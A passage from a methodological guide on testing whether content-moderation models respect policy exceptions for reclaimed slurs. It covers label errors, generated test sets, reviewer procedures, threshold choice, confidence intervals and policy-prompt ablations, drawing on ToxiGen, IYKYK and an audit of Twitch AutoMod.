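The table applies the formula to three observed rates, assuming for illustration that 7.35% of the labels are wrong.

| Observed rate | True rate if the model flags all the hidden violations | True rate if it flags half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9% | 6.8% |
| 30% | 24.4% | 28.4% |
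| 89.5% | 88.7% | 92.6% |

Wrong labels distort the measured error rate most when the model does well. They could hardly have changed AutoMod's 89.5% at level 2, but an observed error rate of 10% can fall to 2.9% once the labels are corrected, because nearly three quarters of the flags were correct.

Testers rarely know *r*, the share of mislabeled violations that the model flags. They can estimate it roughly from the detection rate on the violating controls, but a violation mislabeled as permitted probably looks more innocuous than a control, so the model may flag it less often. The estimate of *e*, the share of examples with wrong labels, is also uncertain. If a tester rereads 100 examples and finds seven wrong labels, the share in the whole set could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%. For a model that flags every violation, an observed false-positive rate of 10% could then mean a true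 rate of anything from zero to about 7%. Reading every example and removing the mislabeled ones is safer than correcting the rate afterwards.

Controls need the same check, perhaps more urgently. For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) generated 274,186 statements by prompting GPT-3 with sample sentences that were either all toxic or all benign, and gave each new statement the label of its samples. In a check with 125 prompts, human raters confirmed the label for 95.2% of the statements from benign prompts but only 67.7% of those from toxic ones. When the researchers also steered GPT-3's choice of words to fool a toxicity classifier, the figures fell to 92.1% and 40.3%.

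GPT-3 is obsolete, and newer generators may produce invalid examples at different rates. But if a third of the attacks generated as controls were actually harmless, a moderation model that classified every example correctly would appear to miss a third of the attacks.

Microsoft's *(De)ToxiGen*, a blog post about the project, reports that GPT-3 often produced examples that the researchers "had trouble labeling". One statement told somebody to stop trying to control a discussion meant for the wider Black community. It averaged 2.7 on a harm scale from 1 to 5, and the raters were unsure what the writer intended. The researchers welcomed such cases because they wanted to explore the line between acceptable and offensive speech. In a test of exceptions, such statements belong with the borderline examples.

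### Examples that need no exception

Most of the published sentences in the AutoMod audit needed no exception, but AutoMod's failure was still visible because it flagged nearly everything. A better model would correctly allow most such sentences, which can hide its failure to apply the exception. Suppose 150 of 200 examples need no exception and 50 do. If the model flags three of the 150 and 30 of the 50, its overall wrongful-flag rate is only 16.5%, even though it ignores the exception in 60% of the examples that need it.

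The tester can find examples that would be permitted even without the exception by showing reviewers only the ban. Any text the reviewers consider permitted can move to a separate set of harmless texts, which the tester can still use to check whether the model applies the ban too widely.

### Goodwill and phrasing that make the test too easy

In one AutoMod sentence, a group of women call themselves strong, independent [slur]s who get things done. Some real posts are just as openly positive, such as "I'm a big black [slur] and I love it!" from *IYKYK*, the study of how communities judge reclaimed language. But *IYKYK* also includes "this [slur] DOUBLED DOWN????", which expresses neither pride nor affection. Hardly any annotators wanted a moderation model to report the second post if its author belonged to the group the slur targets.

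A test set is probably too easy if nearly every permitted example contains a word like "proud" or "love". It is better to ask the generator for both explicit and implicit examples than to delete these words, because a platform that requires clear intent may not permit what is left. "Proud [slur] here, love you all" states a positive attitude, while "Took my wife back to the [slur] bar where we met" implies it through the situation. If reviewers accept both kinds as permitted, comparing the moderation model's flag rates for the two will show whether it depends on the explicit words.

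Some evidence suggests that testing on generated text makes moderation models look more accurate than they are. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, ran five moderation services on seven datasets. The services wrongly flagged the kinds of text that people use generative AI to write less often than short user posts. But the first group included longer texts, some about films and television, so length and topic may explain part of the difference.

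Repetition causes a different error. If 40 of 200 examples begin "As a proud [slur]," and the model flags that opening, this one weakness adds 20 percentage points to the wrongful-flag rate. A search for near-duplicates may miss the repetition because sentences with the same opening can cover different subjects. Sorting the examples alphabetically groups repeated openings together, and the tester can then keep two or three of each.

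### Missing speaker or setting

The prompt may specify that the speaker is a lesbian, but the generated message doesn't always make this clear. If reviewers change their answer when the tester changes who the author is said to be, the message doesn't adequately identify the speaker.

The annotators for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* considered both kinds of author for every post, and they tended to rely more on the author's identity when they thought the slur expressed pride. The corpus is too small for this pattern to be statistically significant. If it holds more widely, showing the speaker's identity is most necessary in the examples that matter most for testing reclaimed use.

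A missing setting is harder to notice because readers fill it in without realising. One post in the corpus said that some women "want a lemonade moment so bad". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé and another thought it was nonsense, so they gave the post opposite labels for its context. Reviewers should therefore write down what they assumed about the speaker and the situation. The tester can then add the missing fact to the message, or move the example to the borderline set if the addition would sound forced.

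### Who should judge the examples

Reviewers need to know the policy, and some also need to know how the group targeted by a term uses it. IYKYK focused on the second kind of knowledge. It recruited annotators through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, three organisations for people in AI research, and gave them no training. Six people judged the 100 posts with a racial slur, another six judged the 100 with a slur for gay people, and nine judged the 100 with a slur for women.

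Belonging to a broad community may not be enough to judge examples of a particular slur. One trans interviewee considered the slur for gay people to be reclaimed mainly by cisgender gay men, and so did not feel entitled to use it. Another interviewee said that one form of the racial slur signals malice more strongly than the other. Reviewers should therefore know the particular word and see it in full, in the form that the moderation model will receive.

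Another problem is that the annotators said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech, which is a personal preference. Someone may dislike a post that the platform allows, or have no objection to one that it forbids. To test an exception, reviewers should read the clause and judge whether it applies to the post.

### Why disagreement should be reported

The IYKYK annotators agreed very little. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is the level expected by chance.

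| Question | Racial slur | Slur for gay people | Slur for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the slur reclaimed, and in what way? | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Report it if the author belongs to the group? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report it if the author does not? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

All the annotators gave the same answer to the first question for only 3–7% of the posts. When they did, they almost always chose "neither" kind of reclamation, and never pride or use within the group. Merging pride and use within the group into one answer raised full agreement to 11–13%, so a tester who kept only unanimous posts would still discard nearly nine in ten.

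*IYKYK* argues that this disagreement among annotators reflects real differences in experience and should not be treated as error. The interviews support that, but some of the disagreement probably has other causes. In a few posts the slur for gay people meant a cigarette, as it can in Britain, and in others the slur for women referred to an actual dog. The annotators also didn't see the poster's profile or the surrounding conversation. The study can't separate these causes from real differences of opinion.

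A tester who writes the examples can remove unclear word senses and supply missing context, so any disagreement that remains is more likely to be about the exception itself. The ToxiGen raters reached an alpha of 0.64 on how harmful the statements were, which suggests that machine-written text doesn't have to cause as much disagreement as there was in IYKYK. But few of the ToxiGen statements contained slurs, so they were probably easier to judge.

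A majority vote hides disagreement among raters. Of the 792 ToxiGen statements in the human check, 93.4% had a majority label, but all three raters agreed on only 55.17%. The next table shows why this matters for a test of exceptions. In it, six reviewers have checked 100 invented examples, and each example has a majority who consider it permitted.

| Reviewers who call the example permitted | Examples | Flagged by model A | Flagged by model B |
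|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 50 | 2 (4%) | 11 (22%) |
| 5 of 6 | 20 | 4 (20%) | 4 (20%) |
| 4 of 6 | 30 | 15 (50%) | 6 (20%) |
| All | 100 | 21 (21%) | 21 (21%) |

When a majority vote decides which examples are acceptable, both models have a wrongful-flag rate of 21%. However, model A mostly flags examples that some people also consider violations, while model B flags more than a fifth of the examples that everybody accepts. Only the separate rows show that model B is clearly worse at respecting the exception.

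#### What IYKYK can and can't supply

The corpus is useful to other testers because it keeps every annotator's answers instead of a single label, but it is less useful as a sample of ordinary posts. According to Chance and Chang, 146 of the 300 texts came directly from Twitter and 141 from DynaHate, whose writers were trying to fool classifiers. Another 11 came from a dataset by Jigsaw, Google's unit for online safety, and GPT-3 wrote the remaining two, which came from ToxiGen. The IYKYK researchers also used a toxicity classifier to select texts with very high or very low scores, which leaves out texts with middling scores.

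For their own audit, Chance and Chang merged the two kinds of reclamation and treated "neither" as derogatory. This works badly for testing platform exceptions. The corpus contains the complaint "i hate being called a [slur]", which neither reclaims the word nor attacks anyone. If most annotators answered "neither", it would count as derogatory, although many platforms allow posts that report such abuse. A tester who reuses the corpus should have reviewers relabel the posts under the platform's clauses.

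### Shared blind spots

Suppose a tester has GPT-4o write and check the examples, then uses them to audit OpenAI's Omni-Moderation. Chance and Chang treat GPT-4o as the general-purpose counterpart of that moderation model. If both models recognise only obvious, cheerful reclamation, GPT-4o will write and approve cheerful examples, and Omni-Moderation will allow them. The wrongful-flag rate will be low because the test leaves out the less obvious posts that Omni-Moderation would wrongly flag.

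In ToxiGen, an older study, Hartvigsen and colleagues measured a related effect by scoring HateBERT on four test sets before and after training it on GPT-3's statements. Each score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random toxic text above a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Test set | Who wrote it | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | GPT-3 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
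| SBIC | People | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | People | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DynaHate | People | 0.47 | 0.66 |

HateBERT improved on all four test sets, but became nearly perfect on the machine-written one. Some of that gap would appear whenever the training and test texts come from the same source, whether human or machine. The result still shows how misleading a generated test can be when a moderation model was trained on text from the same generator. This could easily happen now, since platforms use language models to produce training data, detect abuse and audit their own systems, according to Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection*, a report on a survey by Google researchers.

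Switching to another company's model helps, but it may not remove the problem. Chance and Chang compared the explanations that five models gave for their decisions about slurs. For every pair of models, the average similarity was above 0.9, where 1 means identical, even though their decisions often differed. The measure, BERTScore, tends to give high values to any two English texts on the same subject, so this is only weak evidence that the models share blind spots. The survey also found that training methods give models common tendencies. Models trained to follow instructions tend to miss abuse, while those trained further on human feedback tend to flag too much.

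Kumar and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to write their posts. They recognised that OpenAI models might respond differently to posts written by a model from their own family, so they tested Mistral and Phi-3 alongside three OpenAI models. But because they used only one generator, a difference between the models could be due to size or general ability as easily as to family.

Adding a second generator makes the comparison clearer. In this invented example, two companies' language models each write 100 permitted examples, and each company's moderation model classifies both sets.

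| | Wrongful flags on company A's examples | Wrongful flags on company B's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's moderation model | 5% | 20% |
| Company B's moderation model | 21% | 6% |

The two sets are equally hard on average, and the two moderation models' average rates differ by only one percentage point. But each moderation model does much better on text from its own family, a sign that it shares blind spots with the generator. A tester using only company A's generator would have concluded that company A's moderation model was far better. Two generators can still miss the same kinds of post, so the test also needs human reviewers and some real posts.

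### A checking procedure

A tester can check for all these problems in a single review:

1. Remove drafts that lack the sensitive term, duplicate another draft or repeat a common opening.
2. Mix the remaining permitted examples with the controls and some real posts, in random order.
3. Hide the prompts, the intended labels and any explanations by the generator.
4. Show reviewers the ban without its exceptions, and ask whether each text breaks it.
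5. Show them the full policy, and ask whether it permits the text, forbids it or leaves the matter unclear.
6. Ask which condition decided the answer, and what they assumed about the speaker and setting.
7. Save each reviewer's answers before the reviewers discuss them.
8. Rewrite or drop faulty examples, and have reviewers check the rewritten ones from the beginning.
9. Fix the labels before running the moderation model.

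Hiding explanations in step 3 matters because, according to Help Net Security, research has found that human moderators accept incorrect explanations more often when a language model has written them fluently. Hiding the fact that a machine wrote the examples may matter less, since the ToxiGen raters gave similar harm scores whether they imagined the author was a human or an AI.

The order of steps 4 and 5 keeps the question of whether a text needs the exception separate from the question of whether the exception covers it. The two answers determine where the text belongs:

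| Breaks the ban on its own? | Permitted under the full policy? | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Permitted examples |
| Yes | No | Violating controls |
| No | Yes | Separate set of harmless texts |
| Reviewers disagree, or the policy is unclear | Reviewers disagree, or the policy is unclear | Borderline examples |

"All LGBTQ people should live freely", from the AutoMod audit, would go in the third row. If one of six reviewers disagrees, the tester can keep the text among the permitted examples and report the split, as in the comparison of models A and B. The tester should decide in advance how much disagreement makes a text borderline.

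Step 9 prevents bias in rechecking labels. A tester who sees a surprising flag will want to check whether the example was really permitted. If the tester rechecks only the flagged examples, every wrong label found will lower the wrongful-flag rate, while violations that the model passed will still count as successes. Any later review should therefore include the unflagged examples too.

Three reviewers who spend 30 seconds on each of 500 texts need about 12 hours in total. Finding reviewers may take longer than the review. Of the 54 people who signed up for IYKYK, 21 finished. The annotators for the slur against women left nearly 12% of the required answers blank, partly because one was uncomfortable judging posts that also insulted other groups. Reviewers should be free to skip texts, and the tester should report how many answers each label is based on.

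#### Comparing with real posts

Comparing the generated examples with real posts shows whether the generated ones are too easy. The real posts should contain the same terms and fall under the same exception, and the same reviewers should label both sets. If a moderation model wrongly flags 8% of the generated examples and 25% of the real posts, 8% is too low an estimate for real users. If the rates are similar, the generated set is a more credible substitute for real posts, at least for those terms and that exception.

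Real posts are also imperfect test examples, because they often lack context and a moderation model may have seen them in training. A search of a platform finds only the posts that its moderation left up, so the sample leaves out permitted posts that software wrongly removed. A model similar to the platform's own will therefore tend to do better on this sample than on everything users write. Generated examples don't have this gap, because no platform has filtered them.

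## Running the test and calculating the results

Once the labels are fixed, the tester can submit the examples to the moderation model. Much of this stage is record-keeping, because a flag rate is hard to interpret if nobody recorded the settings or noticed missing messages. The calculations are short, but they can easily make a result look more precise than it is.

### Settings and versions

The tester should save AutoMod's full list of settings before and after the run, because "AutoMod at level 2" is an incomplete record. Twitch lets streamers pick a preset level or set each filter separately. Its developer documentation shows preset 2 with the discrimination filters at 2, bullying at 1 and swearing at 0. Preset 4 puts every filter at 4, including swearing. The 2025 audit kept the profanity filter off, so repeating it with preset 4 would be a different test, in which AutoMod could hold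 a permitted example just for swearing.

Each channel can also have its own public and private lists of blocked words. Twitch's direct check of whether AutoMod would hold a text applies these words too, so a match with a leftover entry would look like AutoMod's own decision. According to *Subscription Types*, Twitch's documentation of its event notices, the current notice for held messages covers only the public list. The tester should empty both lists before the test.

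Commercial services can change without notice. Three of the five services that Hartmann and colleagues audited in 2024 disclosed no date for their models. A tester can still log the time of every request and resubmit the same 20 texts at the start, middle and end of the run. If decisions on those texts change, either the model has changed or it is inconsistent.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from a group of nine governments and the European Union. It covers capability tests, but much of it applies here:

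- Record the model version, provider, settings and version of the test code.
- Keep the full logs, not just the averages.
- Start with small runs to catch mistakes cheaply.
- Write down the plan before collecting results.

The plan for a test of exceptions should name the terms, the threshold, the main comparison and the rule for excluding failed requests. Otherwise the tester could make these choices after seeing which ones give the most striking result.

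### Order and repeated queries

The tester should submit the permitted examples and violating controls together, in random order. If the tester sent all the permitted examples first and the provider updated the model halfway through the test, a difference caused by the update could be mistaken for an effect of the exception.

AutoMod's decisions didn't change when Shukla and colleagues sent the same messages again, so submitting each text once was probably enough. But language models' outputs can vary even at temperature 0, partly because of how providers batch requests, so submitting each text several times is worthwhile.

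Repeated attempts on the same text are not new examples, so a text that a model flags in three of five attempts should enter the analysis once, with a score of 0.6. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates the benefit of repeats for a test whose questions range evenly from very easy to very hard. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions.

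Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier answers, since this can change the model's behaviour. The tester should use the platform's own setting if it is known.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a useful check on the whole procedure, which is to compare two samples from the same model as if they came from different models. The analysis should rarely find a significant difference. If it keeps finding one, the run or the calculation contains a mistake.

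### Messages that go missing

A message that doesn't appear in the chat may have been held by AutoMod, stopped by an earlier filter or lost to a technical fault. Shukla and colleagues compared their logs with the original list to identify the messages that the earlier filter had stopped.

The earlier filter accounted for much of what Twitch caught on some topics. The paper gives its share as 54.8% for hateful messages about sex, sexuality and gender. It describes this as a share of all the examples, but Twitch caught only 17.5% of them in total, so it must be a share of the messages caught.

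How the tester counts messages stopped by an earlier filter can change the result. Suppose that filter stops 30 of 100 permitted examples, and AutoMod holds 35 of the other 70.

| Calculation | Wrongful-flag rate |
|---|---|
| Everything Twitch stopped ÷ all examples | 65% |
| Held by AutoMod ÷ examples that reached AutoMod | 50% |
| Held by AutoMod ÷ all examples | 35% |

The first figure describes what users experience and the second describes AutoMod. The third wrongly counts the missing messages as allowed by Twitch. The tester should report the first two, and resend any message that may have been lost because an account was banned or a connection broke.

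The logs also need cleaning. Twitch's *EventSub Overview* warns that the same notice can arrive twice, and the direct check may return its answers in a different order from the request. Matching notices and answers by message ID solves both problems. The tester can also use the notices to check whether AutoMod reacted to the slur or to something else.

### Keeping the texts private

The violating controls are real insults even though a tester wrote or generated them, so testers should post them in a closed channel or send them directly to the service. Publishing the full set of test texts would make it less useful, because a model trained on those texts could do better on them than on new ones.

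The company that runs the moderation model sees every text the tester submits, so the tester should keep some examples back for later audits. Publishing the generation prompts, the counts and a few samples lets other researchers repeat the test with new examples.

### Results by term and condition

The main results are the wrongful-flag rate and the detection rate for the same terms, and the difference between the two. The tester should also report all three for each term, because an average can hide opposite failures on different terms. In this invented case, a model classified 25 permitted examples and 25 violating controls for each of four slurs.

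| Slur | Wrongful-flag rate | Detection rate | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 88% | 84 |
| B | 8% | 84% | 76 |
| C | 96% | 100% | 4 |
| D | 4% | 16% | 12 |
| All | 28% | 72% | 44 |

How well the model respects the exception depends on the slur. It distinguishes the two uses of A and B well, but it flags C and allows D almost regardless of use. The overall difference of 44 points, which suggests that the model respects the exception moderately well, therefore doesn't describe its behavior on any of the four slurs. The model probably needs a fix for wrongful flags of C and better detection of prohibited uses of D.

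A second table should give the same rates for each condition, such as empowering use and condemnation. The examples for every condition should use the same terms where possible. If C appeared only in the examples of condemnation, errors caused by C would seem to be caused by condemnation.

### Testing several thresholds

If a platform's threshold is known, the main result should use it. Testing other thresholds shows whether a failure comes from the threshold or from the model's scores. Here is another invented model at four thresholds.

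| Threshold | Wrongful-flag rate | Detection rate | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 62% | 97% | 35 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 92% | 51 |
| 0.7 | 18% | 74% | 56 |
| 0.9 | 4% | 31% | 27 |

The difference is largest at 0.7, but a platform that moved from 0.5 to 0.7 would miss 26% of attacks instead of 8%. If the tester chose 0.7 because of this table, the 56-point difference would also tend to overstate the model's performance, since 0.7 may have done well on these examples partly by chance. The International Network recommends adjusting settings on one set of items and reporting results on another.

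The same threshold can affect models differently. Suppose a second model looks worse than the first at 0.5, where it flags 60% of permitted examples and 98% of attacks. At 0.8, it flags 25% of permitted examples and 92% of attacks. It therefore wrongly flags fewer permitted examples than the first model when both detect 92% of attacks.

In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues found signs of poorly chosen thresholds. On ToxiGen, Perspective API ranked a random hateful text above a random benign one 82.9% of the time. But it flagged only 1.2% of the benign texts and missed 75.4% of the hateful ones, so a lower threshold would probably have caught many more hateful texts.

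AutoMod's levels work somewhat like thresholds. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, Shukla and colleagues measured detection rates of 6.31% at level 2 and 6.42% at level 4. Moving from level 2 to level 4 also raised the share of policy-adherence sentences that were flagged from 89.5% to 98.5%. The stricter setting seems to have brought almost no benefit, but the two tests used different texts, and the second included no policy-violating sentences as controls.

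### How precise the AutoMod result is

AutoMod flagged 89.5% of the policy-adherence sentences at level 2 (179 of 200). NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement by the US standards agency, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of test items from performance on the wider population of similar items. The 89.5% figure is exact for these 200 sentences, but it needs an interval when used as an estimate for other sentences and terms of the same kind.

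Miller recommends the usual 95% interval, which is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This works well for large tests, but in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that the interval is too narrow for small ones. In their simulations with 100 examples, 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The method is also unreliable near 0% and 100%. For AutoMod's 98.5% at level 4, it gives an interval from 96.8% to 100.2%, though a rate can't exceed 100%.

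Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which can't go past 0% or 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson for yes-or-no results. For a rate *p* from *n* examples, with *z* = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

This gives about 84% to 93% for AutoMod at level 2, but only if the 200 sentences are independent.

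#### Ten sentences per fragment

The sentences are not independent, because each fragment appears in ten of them. If AutoMod reacts mainly to the fragment, it will tend to flag all ten or none, and the last nine will add little information. The design effect measures how much this matters:

design effect = 1 + (sentences per term − 1) × correlation

The correlation is 0 if decisions on sentences with the same fragment are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are always identical. Dividing the number of sentences by the design effect gives the effective number of examples. With a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 200 sentences provide about as much information as 36 independent ones.

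| Assumed correlation | Design effect | Effective number of examples | 95% interval for the 89.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 84% to 93% |
| 0.28 | 3.5 | 57 | 79% to 95% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 36 | 76% to 96% |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 69% to 97% |

Shukla and colleagues don't report results by fragment, so the real correlation is unknown. The 21 sentences that passed might be spread across all 20 fragments, or nearly all might come from two.

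The 0.28 comes from MGSM, a test with a similar structure that consists of 250 maths questions, each in ten languages. Miller found that allowing for this grouping made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. AutoMod's correlation could well be higher, since the fragments seem to trigger it strongly.

Ignoring a correlation of 0.5 would make the standard error 57% too small. That may not be unusual, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models understate their standard errors by 40–60%.

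A tester who has the results for each term doesn't have to assume a correlation. Miller gives a formula that calculates the standard error directly from grouped results. *evalci* (2026), a software library, instead repeatedly draws whole groups at random and measures how much the average changes. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much results vary between and within groups.

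These methods are less reliable when there are few terms. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small grouped datasets, Miller's formula still gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate had the right coverage at every size. The interval of 76% to 96% is therefore a rough guide. It also assumes that the 20 fragments were a random sample of sensitive terms. The researchers picked them by hand, and no formula can correct for any bias this introduced.

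#### Why more terms help more than more sentences

Adding sentences for the same terms soon stops helping. The next table assumes a correlation of 0.5.

| Terms | Sentences per term | Total sentences | Effective number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 19 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 36 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 38 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 67 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 73 |

Doubling the 200 sentences for 20 terms raises the effective number only from 36 to 38. With 20 terms, it cannot exceed 40 (20 ÷ 0.5), however many sentences the tester adds. Spreading the original 200 sentences over 40 terms raises it from 36 to 67.

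Using fewer sentences per term makes each term's result less precise. Even with ten sentences, five of them flagged, the interval for a term's flag rate is about 24% to 76%. If the main question is how the model treats one slur, the tester needs many varied sentences with that slur.

Testing many terms also produces false alarms. If a tester runs 20 independent significance tests at the 5% level and no real effect exists, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. *evalci* offers Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of the 20 p-values with 0.0025 (0.05 ÷ 20), the next smallest with 0.05 ÷ 19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is not below its threshold.

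### Testing whether the two rates differ

Suppose a model classifies 50 use pairs, each with a different slur.

| | Violating text flagged | Violating text passed |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted text flagged** | 37 | 3 |
| **Permitted text passed** | 8 | 2 |

The detection rate is 90% (45 of 50) and the wrongful-flag rate is 80% (40 of 50). The model flagged attacks more often, but the difference of ten percentage points could be due to chance.

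An exact test uses only the 11 pairs in which the model flagged one text and passed the other. If the way the speaker used the slur made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as eight to three, in either direction, is:

p = 2 × (1 + 11 + 55 + 165) ÷ 2,048 ≈ 0.23

This is weak evidence that the model distinguishes the two uses. A rough 95% interval for the gap runs from −3 to 23 percentage points, so the result isn't evidence that the model ignores the difference either. With the same proportions, 100 pairs would give a p-value of about 0.05, and 200 pairs would give about 0.004.

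Pairing makes a comparison more precise when the model tends to flag both texts in a pair or neither. This tendency is weak here. The model flagged both texts in 37 pairs, and it would have done so in 36 on average if the two decisions were unrelated. Pairing therefore reduces the standard error of the difference only slightly, from 7.1 to 6.5 percentage points.

If several pairs share a slur, the exact test has the same problem as the AutoMod interval and will make the evidence look too strong. The tester can instead calculate the difference for each slur and treat each slur as one observation.

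### When the model makes no wrongful flags

A model that passes all 200 permitted examples may still make wrongful flags. The usual interval would run from 0% to 0%, which is clearly too confident. The rule of three gives a quick upper limit at 95% confidence:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of independent examples

If a model wrongly flags none of 200 independent examples, the upper limit on its wrongful-flag rate is 1.5%, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of passing all 200 (0.985²⁰⁰). If the examples cover only 20 terms and the model treats every sentence with the same term alike, there are only 20 independent examples and the limit is about 15%. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, the tester would need at least 300 independent examples with no wrongful flags.

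## Testing models that read the policy as a prompt

A tester can make AutoMod stricter or more lenient but can't give it different rules. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) point out in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* that changing the rules an older moderation model applies may take newly labelled data or an adapted model. With a policy-prompted model, the platform only has to edit the policy text.

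The tester can also edit the policy text, which makes an extra test possible. Suppose a model allows the post "Proud [slur], happily married to another one." It may have applied the policy's exception, or it may have learned in training that such posts are harmless and ignored the policy. An ordinary test can't distinguish the two. The difference matters when a platform's rules depart from what the model learned in training, as Twitch's may for the one racial slur it never allows.

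Some recent moderation models still have a built-in standard. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a model that classifies conversations without being given a policy. The paper compares it with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Mistral's Shieldstral, whose developers trained them to apply a policy supplied in the prompt. The extra test works on those two models and on general-purpose language models, but not on Iris Content Guard.

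### Deleting, reversing and replacing the exception

The tester runs the same examples under four versions of the policy. This invented policy has one ban and one exception:

| Version | Text of the policy | Correct decision on a proud self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Full | "Slurs are forbidden. Users may use a slur about themselves with pride." | Allow |
| Exception deleted | "Slurs are forbidden." | Flag |
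| Exception reversed | "Slurs are forbidden. Users may not use a slur about themselves with pride." | Flag |
| Exception replaced | "Slurs are forbidden. Users may post links to their own cooking videos." | Flag |

The violating controls break the rules under all four versions, so the model should always flag them.

Any extra text in a prompt can change a model's decisions, so the cooking clause has the same length and position as the exception. It is also a permission, so if the word "may" is enough to make a model more lenient, the cooking clause will lower the flag rate about as much as the real exception does.

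The ban must be broad enough to prohibit the permitted examples once the exception is deleted. A rule against "hateful slurs" is too narrow, since a model could reasonably decide that a proud self-description isn't hateful. Reviewers have compared each example with the ban alone, so the tester should put that same ban in the prompt. If the platform's ban is narrow, deleting the exception leaves no clear correct answer, but reversing the exception still gives one.

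The next table shows six imaginary models and the percentage of texts that each one flags.

| Behaviour of the model | Permitted, full policy | Permitted, deleted | Permitted, reversed | Permitted, replaced | Controls, full policy | Controls, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the exception | 6 | 91 | 97 | 90 | 95 | 96 |
| Strict by habit | 90 | 91 | 92 | 90 | 96 | 96 |
| Lenient by habit | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 94 | 94 |
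| Allows proud uses unless told not to | 8 | 12 | 94 | 11 | 94 | 94 |
| Relaxes after any permission | 55 | 90 | 92 | 57 | 71 | 72 |
| Relaxes towards every slur | 40 | 86 | 91 | 85 | 50 | 95 |

The habitually lenient model allows posts that the exception would cover even when the policy explicitly forbids them, so a stricter platform couldn't rely on it. An ordinary test would miss this problem, because the model has 7% wrongful flags and a 94% detection rate. The model that becomes more lenient towards every slur applies the exception too broadly. The exception cuts its wrongful flags from 85% to 40%, but the controls show that it also misses half of the attacks.

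A single number can summarise how selectively the exception works:

effect of the exception = fall in flags on permitted examples − fall in flags on violating controls

Each fall is the drop from the policy with the cooking clause to the full policy. The model that applies the exception scores (90 − 6) − (96 − 95) = 83 percentage points, and the other five score between 0 and 3. The tester should still report the reversed version separately, because the model that by default allows proud uses scores only 3, even though it clearly responds to an explicit prohibition.

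*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a test of image moderation, uses a stricter score. It pairs two policies that require different decisions on the same image, and counts the pair as correct only if the model gets both right. Such joint scores add little for pairs of texts, as Wang and Song found, but they add a lot for pairs of policies because they expose models that ignore the policy. Suppose a model flags the same half of the permitted examples whether or not the policy includes the exception. It is right 50% of the time under each policy, but its joint score is zero because it never gets both decisions right on the same example.

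The wording of the clause may matter as much as its content. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) recommends sensitivity analyses for prompts that contain a policy, to check how much the decisions depend on the prompt. A tester could write three versions of each clause and report the range of results. Platforms rarely publish their prompts, so an outside tester usually learns how a model handles the tester's wording, not how the platform's system behaves.

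### Chance and Chang's audit of reclaimed slurs

In their November 2026 audit, Chance and Chang tested something close to an added exception on the 300 posts of the IYKYK corpus. They compared four general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) with four moderation models (Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and included Perspective API as an older baseline. Each system had to decide whether a slur was reclaimed or derogatory. For systems that could only flag or score posts, Chance and Chang counted a flag or a score above the threshold as "derogatory".

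They used Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, to measure how well each system agreed with the majority of the community annotators. Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. The systems did best on the slur for women. On the racial slur, every system except Llama 3 scored below zero, and Llama 3 reached only 0.04. WildGuard behaved much like a word filter, flagging every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one. Its developers designed it mainly to screen requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

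Part of the low agreement may come from the prompt. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group the slur targets. The basic prompt for the language models left this out, so their task was somewhat different. A second, "steered" prompt included the assumption and definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. It improved the results for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 and worsened them for Llama 3 and WildChat. Because this prompt added both at once, the gains can't be credited to the definitions alone.

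#### The added line in ShieldGemma's policy

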